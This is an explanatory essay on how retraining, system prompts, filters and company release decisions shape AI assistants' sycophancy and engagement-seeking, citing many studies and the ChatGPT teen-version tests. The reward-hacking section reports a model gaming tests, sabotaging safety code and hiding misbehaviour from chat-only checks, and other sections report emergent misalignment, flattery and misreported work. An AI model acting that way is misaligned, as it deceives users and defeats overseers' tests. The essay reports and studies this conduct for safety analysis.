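In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they acquired in pre-training. On their account, poorly chosen examples are only part of the difficulty.

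Ji and colleagues base their argument on the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly, so fitting a model to several datasets is like compressing them all with one scheme of limited capacity. Such a scheme does best overall by giving priority to the largest dataset. If the pre-training data is k times the size of the alignment data, they derive that training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. With 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, the assistant would lose its aligned behaviour about 10,000 times faster than its grasp of English. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

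The derivation assumes that the model is fitted to all the datasets at once, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. And it's unclear how to count the data in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own practice answers and the developer can have as many as it will pay for.

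The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on one dataset and saved a copy after each third of the training (copies 1, 2 and 3). They sampled each copy's behaviour by having it answer prompts it had not trained on. They then trained copy 1 on copy 2's answers, a step forward, and copy 2 on copy 1's answers, a step back. They compared the training loss of the two runs, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text it's learning, and did the same for the other pairs of copies.

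Training a model back towards an earlier copy gave a lower loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gap varied widely. In one comparison on general instructions, the loss was 0.2268 going back and 0.3229 going forward, while in one on truthful answering the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. On the safety dataset, the most relevant here, the gap for the two Llama 2 models was never more than about 5%. Part of the gap may also arise because the earlier copies' answers were more predictable, and so easier to learn. The direction of the gap is strikingly consistent, but for safety behaviour it is evidence that going back is only slightly easier.

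The second experiment tested the models' written outputs. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training started out better, dropped faster when the opposite training began, and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. The largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for a model such as GPT-5.

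OpenAI regularly retrains ChatGPT. If elasticity holds at ChatGPT's scale, an update meant to improve coding or shorten answers could unintentionally weaken an earlier correction for flattery, unless the company repeats that correction each time.

### What changes inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the change retraining makes inside the network, which processes text through a sequence of layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions. For the largest model, they measured how similarly the two versions arranged the same set of inputs internally, on a scale where 1 means identically. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The weights had also changed most in the layers near the end.

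A further result complicates this apparent evidence that retraining leaves a model's core unchanged. One model fine-tuned on school mathematics scored 37.5% when training updated only its middle layers, against 28% when the same method updated every layer. Restricting the training to the top or bottom fifth of the layers made performance worse. The layers that change most are therefore not necessarily the ones where training helps most. Zhao and colleagues also chose models that had not undergone reinforcement learning, so their findings may not describe the stage at which OpenAI penalised sycophancy.

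Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separated the contribution of fine-tuning from that of pre-training. At each layer of a fine-tuned model, they calculated what the base model's layer would have produced from the same input and subtracted it from the actual output. The remainder is what fine-tuning added, and they could scale it up or down while the model ran. Increasing it by 25% in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, and adjusting it improved scores on some academic subjects by as much as 5%. Fine-tuning had evidently affected which opinions the model endorsed as well as how it phrased them. However, the subtraction works for any pair of models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning is a separate component of the network that someone could remove.

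### A repair that worked only in chat

The most direct support for this view comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They told a model about such exploits, either through extra training documents or in its prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, selecting tasks whose tests it could cheat.

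The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals of its own, which no reward had encouraged. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it attempted sabotage in 12% of trials.

Anthropic then applied its standard safety training, which used human preferences and prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that looked like chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions with software tools. A developer who had tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

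Three remedies did work: preventing the model from earning reward by cheating, including a wider range of situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The researchers call the third remedy inoculation prompting. With it, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

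Anthropic arranged for the cheating to happen, so these figures don't indicate how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the coding tasks and the safety training were of the kind it uses for real products, which makes this stronger evidence than letter-counting. It supports the pessimists about what a standard repair is likely to miss. On whether a better repair is possible it goes against them, because broader training reached the behaviour that chat training had left alone. (Hubinger and colleagues had reported in 2024 that some behaviour trained into a model on purpose can outlast later safety training.)

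### Narrow training with wide effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, which would be unexpected if retraining changed only surface behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same kind of code no longer had this effect.

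That control resembles Anthropic's inoculation prompting. In both cases the model learned to produce much the same outputs, but how it behaved more widely depended on what the context implied about those outputs. Slipping bad code to an unsuspecting customer reflects on character in a way that producing it for a teacher does not. Training plausibly strengthens whatever general tendency best explains the examples, much as the persona selection model would predict.

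*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a test question, recorded before the fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The shift in activations on the training prompts also overlapped considerably with the shift on the test questions. Training appears to have pushed the model along directions that many subjects share, with results that depended partly on the model's earlier state. This fits the pessimists' view that the earlier model matters, but the change is hard to call a surface one.

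Narrow training in honesty may not generalise as widely as narrow training in deceit. Anthropic's chat training was broader than a set of 6,000 code snippets, yet its good effects did not extend to agentic work.

### Trained behaviour that resists change

The elasticity argument also implies that a model should give up its trained behaviour readily, but sometimes it doesn't. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) looked at businesses that build on someone else's model and want it to apply their own rules. They asked two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide whether a platform should remove or allow posts containing possible medical misinformation or hate speech. They first recorded each model's decisions without any policy, then put a more permissive or more restrictive policy in the system prompt. They counted how often the model kept its original decision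 when the new policy required the opposite.

The models kept their original decision in 20.0% to 49.1% of these conflicts under the permissive policy and in 32.6% to 89.8% under the restrictive one. The highest figure came from a Llama model that had judged certain medical claims acceptable and still allowed about nine in ten of them after the instructions told it to be stricter. In seven of the eight combinations of model, subject and policy, the model gave the answer it kept an average probability above 60%, so most of these decisions were not close.

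The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of the new policy, using a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Compliance got worse in six of the eight combinations. In three of those six the researchers had run out of suitable training examples, so the safer conclusion is that light fine-tuning is unreliable. Safety training also may not have caused the original decisions, since a small model may simply apply an unfamiliar policy badly. Barreto and colleagues say that resistance alone isn't enough to identify which training data caused it.

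Even so, the results don't fit the view that everything added after pre-training is easy to remove. If using a system prompt to request a different judgment fails in a fifth or more of the cases where it matters, using one to request candour, the quickest remedy for flattery, may fail similarly wherever the habit of agreeing is strongest.

Researchers have located components responsible for refusal in particular models and changed how often those models refuse by altering these components. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept this as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular. They do not accept that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter", or that findings from one model's layers hold for another's.

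### From refusals to flattery

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, and it may not fully apply to flattery. A refusal usually comes in the first sentence and in response to a recognisable class of requests, while flattery can appear anywhere. For example, an assistant reviewing a novel can open with a criticism and still flatter the author by not mentioning that the plot makes no sense. Changing only how the answer starts would not be enough to remove this kind of flattery, so training that reduced it would probably have to change more of the model.

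Qi and colleagues' explanation for shallow training doesn't depend on the subject, though. It requires only that the model stop producing bad openings before training has dealt with what follows them. With flattery, the bad opening may be the conversation so far, in which the assistant has spent weeks taking the user's side. If the sycophancy reward scored mostly short, new conversations, the model had few chances to learn how to change course in the middle of a long one. The equivalent of the 256 repair examples would be conversations in which the assistant has flattered the user for some time and then stops.

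It's also uncertain how an assistant would behave if its training wore off. Base models have no safety training, so a model that loses its refusals becomes more harmful. The effect on sycophancy is less clear, because supervised training made the open models described earlier more sycophantic on some measures and less so on others. An assistant that drifted back towards its base model could therefore become less flattering but more easily swayed. Ji and colleagues' work on film reviews comes closest to testing tone, and it suggests that a trained positive tone can fade as quickly as trained safety.

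Ulurmak and Kurban report that researchers have found signals related to sycophancy inside selected models and changed the behaviour by intervening on them, but that this does not show that the signals are in the same place across models. OpenAI could learn more about its own case by repeating the token-by-token comparison with versions of a model trained with and without the sycophancy penalty, using flattering answers in place of harmful ones. A difference confined to the first sentence would support the view that retraining changes only surface behaviour, while one that lasted through the answer would count against it.

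Engagement-seeking is even harder to classify, because it may not show in any single answer. A model could encourage people to come back by ending with a question, holding something over for next time or being pleasant company, but each of these is sometimes good service. The Anthropic result suggests that a correction made in one setting may miss related behaviour in another. For example, an assistant that has learned in chat not to overpraise a user's work may still, as a coding agent, overstate how well its own work went.

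## The view that correcting outputs is enough

If only a model's outputs matter, nobody has to determine how deeply retraining changes the model. A tendency to flatter that remains after retraining does users no harm as long as it never affects an answer.

The view has practical points in its favour. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and can restore the old one just as quickly if the new one is worse. Staff can read a prompt or a list of blocked topics line by line, which they can't do with a change spread across billions of weights. A filter on one topic leaves other topics alone, whereas retraining for one trait can disturb others.

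### How the remedies work

A system prompt changes the model's input but not its policy π. With a prompt s, the model draws its answer y to a query x from π(y|s,x) instead of π(y|x). How far the prompt shifts the answers therefore depends on how the model learned to respond to such instructions in training.

A few lines in a prompt can still have a large effect. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on X. xAI blamed lines in Grok's instructions that told it, among other things, to match the tone of the posts it was answering and to keep its replies engaging, and the company removed those lines. Being able to find and delete the cause is an advantage of prompts. But because prompts are so easy to change, a careless sentence can also spoil an assistant's behaviour on every subject.

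A filter uses a classifier, usually a smaller model, to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a listed category. The filter blocks or replaces the text if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

Routing also begins with a classifier, but uses the result to choose which model answers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. This helps only if the second model handles distress better than the first, so routing still depends on training a better model.

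In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a break reminder that showed users a message asking whether this was "a good time for a break", with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Age-specific settings apply several of these remedies together to one group of users.

### What a filter leaves alone

In the business-plan example, adding the thumbs-up signal at full weight made 73% of answers agreeable. Suppose the developer keeps that reward and adds a filter that recognises business plans and replaces 80% of the agreeable answers about them with candid ones. The agreeable share on that topic falls to about 15% (0.2 × 73%), but it stays at 73% on topics the filter does not recognise.

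| Remedy | Agreeable answers on recognised topics | Agreeable answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Filter | 15% | 73% |
| Sycophancy penalty in the reward | 18% | 18% |

The filter does slightly better than the penalty on its own topic. The last row assumes that the penalty works equally well on every topic, which may not hold in real training. If the filter recognises a share q of all conversations, the overall agreeable share is 73% × (1 − 0.8q). At q = 5%, that is still 70%.

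Whether this matters depends on how the harm is distributed. If those 5% of conversations account for 90% of the harm from flattery, the filter removes 72% of the harm while barely reducing flattery overall. If the harm is spread evenly, it removes only 4%. A developer that tested only the recognised topics would report the same fall in both cases, from 73% to 15%.

### The teaser endings of GPT-5.3 Instant

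In March 2026 OpenAI corrected a habit of ChatGPT's that looked very much like engagement-seeking. On 3 March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, with improvements to tone and conversational flow and fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Later that month the company announced another update to reduce "teaser" phrasing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) quotes the notice in French, with three examples that mean roughly "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Its journalist thought such endings were designed to prolong the conversation, and already noticed a difference after the update.

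The quoted notice identifies the phrases but not the method. OpenAI could have added a line to the system prompt, fine-tuned the model on answers with plainer endings, or penalised teasers in the reward. A line in the prompt might have been enough, since TechRadar had found that users could stop the teasers through ChatGPT's custom instructions.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the notice where the teasers came from either. Users may have rated such answers highly, or OpenAI may have preferred a version of the model whose users sent more messages. The model may also have copied the phrases from the example answers, without any ratings or selection favouring them. A model trained to avoid dead ends could plausibly learn to end its answers by inviting a reply, although OpenAI does not connect the two updates.

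Removing the phrases would therefore not show that the pressure had gone. If part of the reward favoured answers that drew another message, a closing question or a polite offer of help could score as well as "You'll never believe". A better test would compare the total number of endings that invite a reply before and after the update.

ChatGPT was still using one of the phrases about six months later. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test of the version for under-18s, quotes an answer to a user in crisis that ended with "If you want, I can help you figure out what healthy eating looks like". OpenAI had promised only to reduce such phrasing, this offer is milder than a teaser, and ChatGPT was running newer models by then. Still, if OpenAI had removed whatever favoured these endings, they would probably not appear in conversations about eating disorders.

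### The teen version of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, it is a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users it estimates to be 13 to 17. OpenAI did not build a separate model, so the launch is close to a trial of output correction alone. Common Sense Media's testers ran a large set of prompts on teenagers' accounts that summer before the launch and repeated them afterwards, for more than 4,000 prompts in total.

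Some corrections seem to have worked. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the mental-health prompts needed a crisis resource, and the share of answers to these that told the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. On drug and alcohol prompts, the share naming a crisis hotline rose from 4% to 58%. But across all 201 prompts, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share referring the teenager to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk.

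The change in follow-up questions, the form most associated with keeping people talking, is the most telling result for engagement. Before the launch, virtually every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, and 28% ended on one. Afterwards, 13% contained a question and 2% ended on one. A developer trying to make an assistant less clingy might want fewer questions, but many of the earlier questions had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. The assistant still offered to continue the conversation, including with a user who described signs of psychosis. The testers did not count these offers, so it is unknown whether they became rarer.

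The romance filter behaved much like the one in the business-plan example. It caught "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered in the role of a partner. On 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, most answers were much the same before and after the launch. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about the tester's use of ChatGPT, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both times.

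Interface features had little effect on what the model did next. With Study mode (which gives hints instead of solutions) turned off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of trials, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 trials, up from about 80% before the launch. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. No reminder appeared when they split three-hour sessions across several chats. OpenAI could fix that fault quickly by counting minutes across chats, but it couldn't change the assistant's friendly manner by correcting a single line of code.

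Age-specific settings must also be applied to the right users. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and their hours of use. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In these prompts, they wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its answers, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

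A change of model may explain some of the differences between the two rounds of testing, including the loss of hotlines, because the rounds ran one after the other and OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The testers also did not calculate how consistently different raters scored the answers.

OpenAI disputed a separate finding that more than a dozen new accounts sent parents no alert during up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It said alerts can work only after the parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain the rating.

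On launch day, Elgan (2026) argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teen version amounted to an admission that OpenAI knows which features cause addiction and attachment and how to switch them off. He thinks OpenAI leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The later tests showed that OpenAI had barely reduced the language of attachment even for teenagers, which suggests that switching it off is harder than Elgan supposed, at least with prompts and classifiers.

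### Whether wellbeing instructions hold

A developer that relies on a system prompt needs the model to keep following it when other instructions conflict with it. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes HumaneBench, a test by the company Building Humane Technology that measures something close to this. The test gave 15 models 800 scenarios, including one in which a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. Each model answered under its normal settings, then with instructions to put wellbeing first, and then with instructions to disregard it. The company scored the answers from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including respect for the user's attention.

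All 15 models behaved acceptably by default, and ForkLog reports that instructions to put wellbeing first improved their scores by an average of 16%. This is decent evidence that prompting can work as a remedy. But when given the opposite instructions, 10 of the 15 became actively harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up.

No sensible developer would tell its own assistant to ignore wellbeing, so the figure of 10 in 15 is weak evidence about ordinary use. It matters more for businesses that build products on these models and write their own prompts. GPT-4o deteriorated under the same instructions that GPT-5 withstood, so the difference must lie in the models, most likely in their training. Training therefore partly determines how long a wellbeing prompt keeps working under competing instructions, even though the prompt was supposed to make that training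 unnecessary.

A well-meant instruction is a more realistic danger. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compared three system prompts that asked for increasing amounts of support. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen had similar safety scores under the first two prompts, but their scores dropped sharply under the most supportive one. Claude and MiniMax stayed roughly level. Across the models, the most supportive prompt raised scores for empathy and lowered them for constructive help. Under that prompt, models often praised harmful goals as admirable commitments, and several helped a user who was drinking alone hide the bottles from his family. A developer that found its assistant cold after correcting it for flattery might easily write such a prompt.

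### When a patch conflicts with training

*Position* accepts that product features are quicker to revise and easier to govern than training objectives. It recommends several, such as letting users choose between an assistant that carries out requests and a coach that challenges them. But it argues that if training still rewards short-term approval, the features will keep conflicting with the model, and that "deployment optimization" may weaken them over time.

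HumaneBench found that even under normal settings, models encouraged people to continue after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break. A break reminder can therefore conflict with an answer in the same session that encourages the user to stay.

The paper doesn't explain how the filter would weaken, and a deployed model with fixed weights can't learn to evade it. But selection between versions could weaken it. Suppose two candidate models each give flattering answers 73% of the time, but the filter catches 80% of the first model's and only 50% of the second's, because the second flatters in less familiar words. Users then see flattering answers 15% of the time from the first model and 37% from the second. If users return more often to the second model and the company releases the one with the higher return rate, it will have unintentionally weakened its filter.

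New preference data could have a similar effect. During the teen tests, ChatGPT interrupted an escalating conversation about psychosis to ask which of two responses the user preferred. Common Sense Media also found that OpenAI uses teenagers' chats for training by default. A company can therefore collect approval data in the same conversations its safeguards are meant to protect, though neither finding shows that OpenAI used those preferences as a reward.

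The objection is weaker when the harmful cases are few and easy to recognise. A request for a method of self-harm is usually identifiable from its wording, and a filter that blocks the answer works whether or not the model was trained for approval. A developer can update the filter with each release and test it against known examples. The objection also has little force against controls that don't depend on the model. Quiet Hours, which lets a parent block a linked teenager from using ChatGPT at night, works the same way regardless of how the model was trained, although testers got round it by changing the device's time zone.

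Output correction is least suited to harm that builds up over many outputs, none of which is harmful alone. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to tell a friend once, and there would be no reason for a filter to block it, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. *Position* suggests that software could watch for repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence, and slow the conversation down. That would extend output correction from single answers to whole conversation histories, but the model would still have to say something candid once the conversation had slowed.

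## The view that the objective lies in the company's decisions

Rewards, prompts and filters act on a particular model, but the company decides which model to release. On the fourth view, those decisions shape what an assistant optimises over several years more than any single training run does.

### How selection can work against a reward

Suppose a developer trains five candidate models on the same wellbeing reward. The models differ slightly because training involves chance and the developer varied the data. The developer gives each candidate to a sample of users and records how many come back the next day. The figures are invented.

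| Candidate | Score on the wellbeing reward | Flattering answers | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 14% | 40.1% |
| B | 0.80 | 16% | 40.4% |
| C | 0.80 | 18% | 40.3% |
| D | 0.80 | 20% | 40.8% |
| E | 0.79 | 22% | 41.2% |

The wellbeing scores are almost equal, so the developer considers all five candidates acceptable and releases E for its return rate. The candidates flatter in 18% of their answers on average, but E does so in 22%, so choosing E adds four percentage points of flattery that no reward signal favoured.

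A large company can detect even such small differences in return rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between D and E, the developer would need about 240,000 users for each candidate. A start-up wouldn't have that many, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

Whether the four points build up from one release to the next depends on where the developer starts each time. If it goes back to the same base model and the same example answers, the next candidates will average 18% again and the released model will stay near 22%. If it starts from E, or uses E's answers as examples, some of the extra flattery carries over. Let c be the fraction of that excess which each round of training removes, and g the number of points selection adds. The excess e then changes from one release to the next as

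e_next = (1 − c) · e + g

and settles at g/c. With g = 4 and c = 0.5, it settles at 8 points, so the assistant flatters in 26% of its answers. With c = 0.1 the limit is 40 points, or 58% of answers. After five releases, about a year's worth at GPT-4o's pace, the second assistant would already be at 34%.

So the fourth view requires only that the wellbeing reward be weak compared with the pressure from selection. A release rule can also limit the drift. If the developer refuses to release any model that flatters in more than 20% of its answers, it has to choose D, and later releases can't exceed 20% either. Like the sycophancy penalty, this rule works only as well as the test detects flattery.

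### What OpenAI measures

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because staff had been used to asking whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o candidate with a good return rate despite its own testers' objections.

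This fits OpenAI's August 2025 statement about watching return visits, and adds evidence of how much weight those visits could carry when they conflicted with staff judgment.

Later that August, GPT-5, with the sycophancy penalty described earlier, replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025), the backlash led OpenAI to partially restore the old model within 24 hours. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

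This sequence is good evidence for the fourth view. The revised reward had worked by OpenAI's measurements, and commercial pressure then led the company to restore some of what the revision had removed. But a company that cared only about return visits probably wouldn't have released GPT-5 in that form, or kept it as the default after the complaints. A company could also meet a target for daily users through faster answers or better search instead of warmth.

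In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and a place at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Tangermann takes this as a plan to raise engagement even if it means more sycophancy. He may be right, but user signals also include corrections and complaints, and in the same memo Altman postponed work on advertising so that the company could improve ChatGPT's quality.

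*ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian*, an article in The Decoder, summarises a report from The Information that goes further, describing signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training. If so, engagement influenced the training itself as well as the choice among finished models, and OpenAI would need to revise the reward after all. The claim is second-hand, though, and doesn't identify a reward signal. The Decoder cites ChatGPT's habit of offering several follow-up suggestions as a visible result, but a model could have learned that in other ways.

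OpenAI's default model of May 2026 avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). It also draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. People have less to repeat but more to lose by moving to a competitor, so the update could lower one measure of engagement and raise another.

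### Advertising and subscriptions

The fourth view also covers what a company charges for, because revenue affects which measurements managers care about. With advertising, income from a user depends roughly on the number of visits, the answers per visit, the share of answers that carry an ad and the price of each ad. A company can therefore ignore time spent and still earn more from each additional visit.

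OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test ads in the United States on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them away from subjects such as mental health and politics. It said ads would not influence answers, that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. These principles do not mention return visits, the measure OpenAI had said it watches.

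In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, that users dismissed few of them, and that their relevance was improving. The company prepared to expand the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These results help show whether people tolerate the ads, but they would look the same whether or not ad revenue had begun to influence the choice of models.

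Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over the ads on 9 February 2026, after two years as a researcher working on safety policy and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't consider advertising wrong in itself and accepts that models are expensive to run. She doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* describes how she compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data, and worried that people had confided in ChatGPT because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". Because her argument is a forecast about incentives, trust figures from the first weeks of a pilot can't refute it. It also can't show that ads have changed any answer.

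Anthropic has drawn the opposite conclusion about the same measurements. *Claude is a space to think* explains that the company will keep its assistant free of ads because even ads beside the conversation would reward the company for how long people use Claude and how often they return. It says these metrics "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". In its example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. *Reflect with Claude* presents a dashboard where people can review up to 12 months of their use and decide whether it fits their goals.

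Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so giving up ads costs it less than it would a company with a very large free service. It also leaves itself room to change its mind, promising only to be open about its reasons if it does. The post doesn't explain which measurements decide between Claude models. According to AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*, Altman called Anthropic's campaign on the subject dishonest and its product one for "rich people", and argued that free access gives people agency. His self-interest doesn't make him wrong about access, because people who can't afford an assistant don't benefit from its better incentives.

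Subscriptions don't remove the problem either. Someone who renews out of attachment pays as much as someone who renews because the assistant is useful. An early example is Replika, which lets people create AI friends and once ran on OpenAI's technology. Its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. A company that sells companionship has to treat users' wish to come back as a success, because companionship is what they are paying for.

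OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders. She told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Whether people come back to what helps them

OpenAI's direct reply, published in August 2025, is that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term. The company added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. On this view, selecting for return visits would also select for usefulness.

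Part of that reply has independent support. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Agarwal and others that infers people's considered preferences from when they return to a platform. Coming back the next day may involve more of a decision than continuing to scroll, which people often do on impulse, so a company that switches its measure from time spent to return visits has probably chosen a better one.

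If a company releases whichever version of an assistant brings more users back, whether it picks the more helpful one depends on whether users can judge the help they received. Suppose version P helps 70% of users and pleases 60%, while version Q helps 60% and pleases 80%. Satisfied users return 60% of the time, and the rest return 30% of the time. In coding, users can see whether the program runs, so they are satisfied when they are helped. P then has the higher return rate, 51% against 48%, and the company releases it. With advice about a marriage, users may know only whether they liked the answer, so they are satisfied when they are pleased. Q then has the higher return rate, 54% against 48%, and the company releases the less helpful version.

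Dependence is a further difficulty because the product can change people's reasons for returning. Someone who has stopped ringing friends may correctly judge that an evening with ChatGPT feels better than an evening alone. Each visit is then reasonable, though the person might have been better off never forming the habit. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This counts against treating frequent use as a sign of benefit, although unhappy people may use chatbots more.

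OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million of 800 million people, too few to change the average return rate much. OpenAI may therefore be right that most people come back because the product helps them, but it couldn't tell from the average if the product were harming a minority. Reporting return rates separately for different uses, such as coding and late-night personal conversations, would make the measure more informative.

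### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook tried replacing one engagement measure with another that was meant to serve people better. It moved its News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees, away from time spent and towards "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave wellbeing as a reason and cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did people less good, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021) recounts.

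The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal Facebook documents on what followed. Under the new scheme, a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for up to 30, with adjustments for how closely people were connected. Ten substantial comments could outweigh 200 likes, even if all ten were angry. Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's researchers found much the same thing.

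They reported that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it produced comments and reactions, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). They also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". By May 2018 an employee had prepared a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Gizmodo later published among other leaked documents.

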